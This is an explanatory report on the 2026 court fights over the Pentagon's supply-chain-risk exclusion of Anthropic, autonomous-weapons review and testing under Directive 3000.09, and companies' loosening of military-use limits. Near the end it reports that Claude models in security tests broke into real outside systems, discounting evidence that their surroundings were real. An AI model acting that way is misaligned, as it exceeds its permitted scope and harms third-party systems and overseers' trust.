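Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March in two letters, each under a different law, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Section 3252 of Title 10 protects the Pentagon's national-security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the Section 3252 designation and in Washington over the Section 4713 designation.

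The only analysis behind the section 3252 designation was Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The ban also covered contractors' defence work. Counted from 5 March, the 180 days would have ended on 1 September, but by July the Department-wide deadline had moved to late September.

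Civilian agencies acted faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

The American campaign in Iran began on 28 February, the day after the two posts, and the military reportedly used Claude to propose targets in it. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). It is unclear how long the reported use of Claude continued.

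If the Department truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model, it is hard to see why it would keep using the model in a war for up to six months and threaten the company with prosecution if it did not help. But dropping a tool overnight in the middle of a campaign is also dangerous, and the Department's inability to do so supports its complaint that it had come to depend on a supplier it could not control.

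The government also kept working with Anthropic on other projects. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to find and fix software weaknesses, and Amodei held talks at the White House about collaborating on it. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model around the same time. Trump's order covered every agency and every use, so it can't be explained by distrust of the model in combat, which a government could reasonably have while trusting the same model to look for software flaws.

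### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation, but left the Department free to stop using Claude or move to another supplier by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay and obeyed the injunction for the next five months.

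On 27 August Lin decided the case without a trial because the relevant facts were not in dispute. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as covering covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on its contract terms.

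The Department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations require:

- The Secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted the conclusion in six identical notices, and none of them discussed any alternative.
- The risk assessment has to come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.
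- Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to answer before the government acted, because nobody had shown an emergency. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing.

Some of the government's positions weakened as the case went on. Its lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. They argued that he could not have meant the order as written, though he had never withdrawn it. In his second sworn declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned the risk that Anthropic would interfere during an operation.

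Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also accepted that the Department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but objected to the penalties, which she found to be retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic had less success at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under section 4713 directly. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Department obtains vital AI during a war. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

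Two of the three judges expressed doubts at the hearing on 19 May about Anthropic's attempt to block the supply-risk label. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth's decision was a "spectacular" overreach. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

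The judges divided the same way on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion. Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The person must do this to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

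The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design because training determines that design, and manipulates its function because training it to refuse some tasks changes what it does for users. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

The court relied partly on Anthropic's own statements that it trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles and blocks help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Katsas also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users, and to the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the majority thought motive irrelevant because the law is about what a supplier does to a product.

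Anthropic had argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant hostile conduct, so "manipulate" should be read the same way. The majority has a fair textual answer, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

The majority's reading is too broad. Every software company decides what its product will and will not do, so if a deliberate limit on a product's function counts as manipulation, almost all software meets the definition. The only real check is then the Secretary's judgment that excluding a particular supplier is necessary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

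### How the courts could disagree

The rulings rest on different laws, which accounts for much of the difference between them.

| Point | Section 3252, San Francisco | Section 4713, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts, besides sabotage and malicious functions | "Otherwise subvert" | Extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
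| Notice to the company | Required before the government acted | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed over whether the speech caused the harm. The wording cannot explain this disagreement, because both courts applied the same First Amendment.

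The majority concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its views. Katsas drew this conclusion from the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department awarded it a $200 million agreement in July 2025. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when he refused the term.

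Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks. Michael was still close to a deal by email on 4 March, so she reasoned that Anthropic's private bargaining position could not have made the company intolerable to the government. In her view, the government was publicly punishing Anthropic for its public criticism while still negotiating in private. She also cited the government's statement in court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the fear, signing the contract would not have removed it.

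The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general campaigning did not provoke the exclusion. It is weaker evidence about February, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, and the dates cannot separate the effects of the two. Michael's memorandum lists both the company's insistence on contract terms and its conduct in the press as reasons the risk grew.

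Anthropic's refusal alone would probably have led the Department to stop buying Claude. It would not obviously have led the president to ban the company from agencies unrelated to war, or Hegseth to order a boycott. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, while Lin had all the measures before her, so each court may have been right about most of what it decided. But the rulings do conflict on the designations, because Lin found that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

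### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Henderson's dissent said that the law on supply-chain risks does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That summary probably left out the word "not", since the passages that news organisations quote show the opposite.

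In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk, she warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat. Because she found that the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether the exclusion violated the First Amendment.

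Henderson's description of the contractor's choice is accurate, and the majority does not really dispute it. They disagree over whether Congress meant to give the Secretary that much leverage. The Secretary must still make written findings and let the supplier respond. But the panel accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was available, so those steps may not restrain a Secretary who has already decided.

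On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, and the seventeen former national-security officials backed the company that month. Before the decision, fifteen outside briefs had supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, had supported the government. Morse predicts that the court will probably grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

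The exclusion stands for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active legal requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology in their defence work. Anthropic's win in California does not protect them because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

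### What the dispute cost

Anthropic's figures come mostly from sworn statements by its executives, which the government did not rebut. If all the measures took effect, the company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Department. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in defence.

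The direct loss was much smaller, because the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Most of the projected harm came from other companies' fear of being caught between Anthropic and the Pentagon. That is why Hegseth's boycott mattered so much, even though it had no legal basis and Lin suspended it within a month.

The forecast of billions assumed that the boycott and the ban at civilian agencies would continue, so it is probably too high for the exclusion that survives. The government made a related point in court by citing the company's growth between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic during those months. According to Military Times, Anthropic still told the press in September that the designation had cost it billions in lost business and had damaged its reputation in the months before its stock-market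 listing.

Lin's ruling contains no figure for the Pentagon's own costs. The Department had to replace Claude on its classified networks while it was fighting a war, but it had moved most of that work by September. That speed suggests that losing Claude was manageable, though it doesn't show whether the replacements are as good. The government offered no evidence that five months under Lin's injunction had harmed national security.

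The measures also burdened contractors. Trade associations told Lin that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships as a result, and that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in Washington for four industry groups, argues that these burdens have no justified connection to the Department's dispute with Anthropic. Many of the companies had used a popular model in their software and had no opinion on autonomous weapons.

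### The next supplier

A future Secretary who wants to exclude a supplier over its restrictions has little reason to use section 3252 again. Section 4713 has a broader definition, and every challenge under it goes to the D.C. Circuit, which has already accepted that definition. Unless the full court or Congress changes this, Lin's reading of section 3252 will do little to help the next supplier. Her findings on retaliation and on Hegseth's boycott would be more useful, because they limit how far the government can go beyond its own purchases.

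The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies most strongly to restrictions that a supplier builds into the product, because the court was concerned that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its limits through training. The Department has less to fear from a supplier that sets its limits only in writing and would respond to a breach by filing a claim. This is a problem for anyone who wants restrictions to work, since trained refusals are the safeguard most likely to keep working on a network the supplier cannot see. The same reasoning could apply to the filters that OpenAI says it controls, although the Department has shown no wish to exclude OpenAI.

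A supplier could reduce the danger by agreeing with the customer, before delivery, on a list of tasks the model will refuse, and letting the customer test those refusals. The refusals would still fall within the majority's definition, which has no exception for restrictions the supplier discloses. But the Department would find it harder to say that it did not know how the model would behave, and a court could point to the agreed list and testing as a milder measure.

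Public criticism has also become riskier. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. The D.C. Circuit formally protected Anthropic's right to campaign but allowed the Department to act on the company's refusal. If a company announces its refusal publicly, the government can easily claim that it was reacting only to the refusal. Anthropic's private emails helped it more in court. Lin relied on their respectful tone and offer of a handover when she rejected the government's portrayal of the company as hostile.

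The contract could set the terms of the handover in advance. Both sides wanted Claude to stay for a transition period, and they might have avoided some of the conflict if the agreement had specified the length of that period, stated which restrictions applied until it ended and made clear that declining new terms was not a breach. Such a clause could not remove the Secretary's power under section 4713, but it would give him an alternative to using it. A supplier could also cite the clause when the Secretary had to explain why no less intrusive measure would work.

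Anthropic had many customers outside defence and could pay for two lawsuits at once, but a smaller drone-software company that lost at least half of its defence revenue might close before a court heard its case. Integrators also have good reason to choose a model without restrictions, because a supplier's exclusion can force them to rebuild a product at short notice. Suppliers can therefore expect their own partners to press them to drop their limits, even without any threat from the Pentagon.

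Even a complete victory would not have restored the Pentagon as Anthropic's customer. Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and neither would Henderson's reading of the law. A court can protect a supplier's right to compete for other work and to sell to other contractors, but the Pentagon may still refuse to buy a model that comes with limits.

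## Testing whether an AI system is ready for a weapon

A restriction based on an AI system's unreliability needs a test for when to lift it. A supplier could try to borrow one from the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The White House has ordered an update to the directive, but it has not been made public, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

### Which weapons need senior approval

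Most weapons that use AI never reach the senior review. The Department of Defense requires it only for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and exempts weapons that it intends to use in one of these ways:

- as a semi-autonomous weapon, with no autonomous mode
- under an operator's supervision, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, with only equipment as targets
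- under an operator's supervision, to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again with only equipment as targets
- to apply non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, to equipment.

Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how it is used. If a unit wanted to send a base's missile-defence gun out to hunt vehicles, its commander would first need specific approval. Programmes are also supposed to record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

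A language model that proposes targets to a planning staff falls outside the review, because an officer selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system. In June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, NDTV reported. Such a network might need senior approval under the CSIS proposal, but it probably doesn't under the current text, as long as officers choose the targets.

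A weapon that needs approval goes through two reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post and is therefore one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

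| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and training |
| Reliability | A test plan exists, to a standard that fits the harm a mistake could do | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
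| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safety features are in place, and someone monitors for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Correction | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review is required only before "formal development", which starts at a fixed milestone for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. A team can therefore design a weapon and build early prototypes without asking anyone senior. The second review is required before "fielding", which excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a unit could try out an autonomous drone in an experiment before that review.

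A later version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to put it outside the original approval. The Directive doesn't define how large those changes must be, which is a problem for a weapon built around a model that its developer replaces several times a year.

### What the tests have to show

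The testing rules apply more widely than the senior review, covering semi-autonomous weapons and those exempt from the review, whatever purchasing route the programme takes. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the commander's limits on time and area.

Testers must try to break into the software and look for behaviour its designers did not anticipate. They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. After a weapon passes its first operational tests, engineers must test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Under the Directive, they should use simulation and automated tools whenever feasible.

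The Directive sets no failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking anything. Avoiding a single figure makes sense, because an interceptor over an empty sea and a drone hunting trucks in a town should not have to meet the same one. The Directive makes the research under secretary responsible for work towards "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it includes none itself. A supplier that wanted to end its restriction when the weapon "passes the Directive" would be relying on a threshold that somebody else chooses and may never publish.

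The White House memorandum of June 2026 might have helped. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI to White House officials. The methods can be classified as needed, and will be published afterward only "where appropriate".

Suppliers are not among the reviewers. The working group that supports the review includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, but all its members must be federal employees or serving members of the military. Anthropic's best argument for being consulted was that it knows how its models fail. Under this procedure, the reviewers get that information only if the programme office asks for it and passes it on.

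### Who can waive the review

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision for keeping this waiver. The waiver removes only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, and the separate duty to test still applies. The larger threat to testing is probably Hegseth's monthly board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute.

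Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, to tell the defence committees within 30 days when the Directive changes, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These provisions do not require the Pentagon to tell the public.

Little about the review is public. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. It was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

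That article covers a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, who worried that 90 days was too short to rewrite the Directive. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, after which a host country might close its bases to American forces. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Suppliers can use Gallego's argument to show that testing serves military as well as humanitarian interests.

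### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Directive has not visibly changed since 2023, but the office that checks the tests has changed. This independent office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, decides whether major weapons have been tested adequately. Under the Directive, it also sets test standards for autonomous weapons and decides what data each programme must collect after the first operational tests.

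In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results at the Senate's request in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which it sent to Congress on 30 June. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the main figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, but the number of staff fell by less because many posts were already vacant. The testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which speeds up weapons purchases by skipping some of the usual steps.

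Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Some of the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Staff also told GAO (2026) that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests, though GAO's summary does not describe a weapon that escaped testing this way. However, DOT&E's acting director wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing.

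A programme outside the office's oversight still has to test its weapon. But the service that wants the weapon largely judges the results, and there may be no independent reviewer to ask for more data when the software changes.

Testing of autonomous weapons may move even closer to their users. The National Law Review reports that under Project Agincourt, a joint task force would handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Such a command would understand drones better than a general testing office with 46 people, but it would also be judging weapons it badly wanted.

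Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 has already shortened approvals for systems that shoot down or disable drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Each service must use test results that another has already accepted, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the paperwork continues.

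The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. That is fair when drones are attacking a base, because an untested defence may still be better than none. But it would be a poor rule for a weapon that searches for targets, because waiting another month to use it may do no harm.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a supplier and the Pentagon agree that a drone may choose its own targets once it picks a wrong one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

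Showing that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 attacks takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A drone that failed exactly once in 1,000 attacks would get through that many trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. Twenty perfect demonstrations would not rule out a drone that picks the wrong target in one attack out of seven.

If one trial fails, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one failure, which is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the drone needs about 4,700 trials. The table gives approximate numbers for other targets.

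| Failures during testing | Trials to show fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The parties should agree on the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. If a maker could run 3,000 trials, start again after any failure and report only the clean run, a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A restart is legitimate if engineers have fixed the fault, but the earlier trials then no longer count.

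Requiring a test with no failures can also reject a good drone. A drone that fails once in 10,000 attacks, ten times better than required, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the parties plan 4,700 trials and allow one failure, the same drone passes about 92 per cent of the time. The longer test is no easier for a bad drone to pass.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the number of attacks. At 1,000 targets a day, the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, a weapon with this failure rate would attack something it shouldn't about once a day.

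The definition of a failure matters just as much, because a test that counts only wrongful attacks would reward a drone that never fires. The test needs a separate limit on missed targets. It also needs enough scenes in which a mistake is possible. If only one trial in 100 has a bus near the target, 3,000 trials give the drone just 30 chances to hit a bus. If it hits none, the test shows only that it hits a nearby bus less than about 10 per cent of the time.

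The trials also have to be independent. Twenty drones that fly together over the same foggy valley and run the same software will tend to make the same mistake. For a test of 150 flights with 20 drones each, the cautious count is therefore 150 trials, not 3,000. The bound on the failure rate is then 2 per cent, twenty times higher than it would be with 3,000 independent trials.

Live trials are expensive, particularly for one-way drones that destroy themselves. Simulation makes 3,000 runs affordable, but it only measures how the software performs in the simulator. Testers can use simulated runs to look for failures and a smaller number of live flights to check whether the simulator predicts what happens outdoors. If the live results don't match the simulator's predictions, the simulated runs should not count towards the 3,000.

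### Recent evidence

The most recent official evidence covers how carefully programmes manage risk but does not measure how often their systems fail. On 14 October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) carries NPR's account of the survey. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Department's 2021 responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment.

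Ten projects are too few to represent the other 290, and some were at an early stage. Good teams also find risks, so the six are not necessarily the worst of the group. The three who did not know about monitoring are more troubling. Senior officials must verify that monitoring is in place before they field an autonomous weapon, so a programme that has not planned for it would have to add it late.

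The tenets come from a memo, which GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished from a binding instruction. The rules for weapons are firmer because the Directive itself requires their AI to follow the Department's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. Few people are available to help with either the tenets or these requirements. The division that teaches the guidelines could hire ten staff from 2023, but had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and to define the responsibilities of the office that oversees responsible AI, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

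In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

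The four incidents involved no weapons and do not give a failure rate, but they raise a problem for testing any weapon that runs on a similar model. A trial predicts behaviour in battle only if the model acts the same way in both, and these models treated a real situation as an exercise. A model that made the same mistake in combat could take risks with real people because it believed they were simulated. Testers could vary what they tell the model about its situation and compare the results, but they could never be sure they had tried every cue that affects its behaviour.

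Combat conditions are realistic, but combat provides poor data for estimating how often a weapon fails. The Russian Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six. Even if the other five worked perfectly, which nobody has shown, one failure in six is consistent with a true failure rate from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The drone also seems to have flown into a building on the way to its target. A test of target recognition alone would have missed that failure, so trials have to cover the whole attack.

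### Why a good result can expire

The 3/n rule assumes that the attacks in battle come from the same mix of situations as the trials. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not meant for. Three thousand clean trials are evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of robustness.

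An enemy can make an AI weapon fail more often than it did in testing by choosing the situations it faces. Suppose a drone mistakes a truck for a missile launcher only when the truck carries a long pipe at a certain angle, which happens once in 10,000 ordinary scenes. The drone would probably pass the test. But an enemy who discovered the weakness could park such trucks beside a hospital, where the failure rate would be close to 100 per cent. Testers can hire a team to look for weaknesses for several weeks. This produces a list of faults and a sense of how hard they were to find, which is valuable but can't be converted into a failure rate.

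New terrain has a similar effect even when the enemy does nothing. Trials in a desert do not show how well the drone recognizes vehicles in snow or between houses. The September memo on counter-drone weapons tries to limit repeated tests, which saves time where the Army and the Navy face the same threat in similar places. But 1,500 trials in a desert and 1,500 at sea count as 3,000 only for a force that will fight equally in both. For a commander at sea, only the 1,500 sea trials count, so the bound is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000.

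A model update changes the weapon, because retraining alters the weights, and a version that is better on average can be worse on some kinds of scene. Strictly, the trials have to start again from zero after each update. If the Pentagon installed each new model within the 30 days Hegseth wants, a full test would need 100 trials every day, with no time to investigate a failure.

Engineers can save some of that work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and examining only those where the answers differ. If the two versions make the same choice in 2,990 of 3,000 scenes, people can study the other ten closely. Recorded scenes do not react to the drone, though, so this method cannot replace flights against a live opponent. Engineers could also freeze the model inside the weapon while the planning staff use newer versions. The weapon would then lag behind the best available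 model, but its test results would still apply to it.

Parnas's objection to the missile shield, that nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack, still holds. Trials of a drone that attacks parked launchers in one known region can resemble the real task closely enough for the calculations to be meaningful. A supplier could reasonably accept a test for the drone and reject one for the shield.

### Comparing the system with people

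A military customer can object that 1 in 1,000 is an arbitrary standard and that the system should be compared with soldiers, who also attack the wrong targets. This objection is sound, because if trained crews make a mistake in 1 attack in 100 and the system in 1 in 500, more people would die if the system were kept out of use, even though it fails the 1 in 1,000 standard.

Someone then has to measure how often people fail. Investigators study strikes that went wrong, so they may know the number of errors, but to calculate a rate they also need the total number of decisions, including those when a crew looked at a possible target and correctly held fire. People and software also have to be compared using the same targets, images, time limit and definition of a mistake. Giving a crew an hour to study a building and the software two seconds is unfair unless each would really work under those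 conditions.

Comparing the error rates of crews and software requires large samples. Suppose crews err in 2 per cent of decisions and the software in 1 per cent. To detect that difference with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real difference, a study needs about 1,800 decisions from each. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, it needs about 18,500 from each. Showing the same recorded scenes to crews and software would reduce the number, but crews in a quiet room do not feel the fear and fatigue that cause some mistakes in combat.

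The study should also include decision support, which the military uses now, because automation bias could make officers do worse with the software than they would alone. Comparing machines only with unaided soldiers would leave out an arrangement that a supplier like Anthropic already permits.

An AI system can be more dangerous than human crews with the same error rate because copies of the same software share their mistakes. Crews differ, so if one mistakes a tractor for a target, the others usually won't, but a thousand drones running the same software could all attack tractors on the same morning before anyone noticed. A supplier could therefore ask for a lower average error rate than people achieve, or for a limit on how many drones run the same version until it has some record in use.

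Test results will probably differ by task. Software may be better than people at stopping a missile that arrives in 90 seconds, but worse at telling a farmer's truck from a launcher in a village. If so, a restriction justified only by unreliability should end for missile defence and remain for identifying targets in villages.

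## What happens to restrictions when capable systems appear

None of the best-known companies that loosened a restriction on military use did so because its system had passed a reliability test. Google and OpenAI dropped broad bans as AI became useful to armed forces, and both now supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The loosening has four plausible causes. A rival may supply what one company refuses. The military may come to depend on a system and resist losing it. Companies and governments may narrow the definition of the restricted use. Systems may improve until unreliability is no longer a good reason to refuse. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so it matters which ones the cases support.

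### Google after Project Maven

The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 asked the company to end its work on drone footage and to promise never to build technology for war.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, and published AI principles. These ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, along with surveillance that violates international norms. They left the company free to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and similar tasks. The principles might not have barred Maven, because its software labelled images and did not fire weapons. The ban was therefore narrower from the start than what the protesters had demanded.

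Google removed its list of forbidden uses in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and another senior executive, James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Fourteen months later, Google signed the classified agreement that permits "any lawful government purpose".

### OpenAI's shrinking ban

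Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses, which would have covered an army using a model to schedule its trucks. The company then deleted those words but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones.

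The February 2026 contract goes much further and allows all lawful purposes, including helping officers who choose targets. In just over two years, OpenAI's ban shrank from all military uses to one kind of weapon under certain conditions.

### The seven agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Reflection is a startup that builds open-weight models, and SpaceX had taken over xAI earlier in the year. The announcement probably covers deals that OpenAI had already signed in February and Google in April.

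The public record shows much more about those two companies' terms than about the others'.

| Company | Evidence that it accepted lawful use | Limits that are public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published contract wording allows "all lawful purposes" | A conditional ban on directing autonomous weapons; no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Google | The company confirmed "any lawful government purpose" | Reported advisory wording on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance; no veto |
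| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, SpaceX | The Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" | None in any published contract wording |

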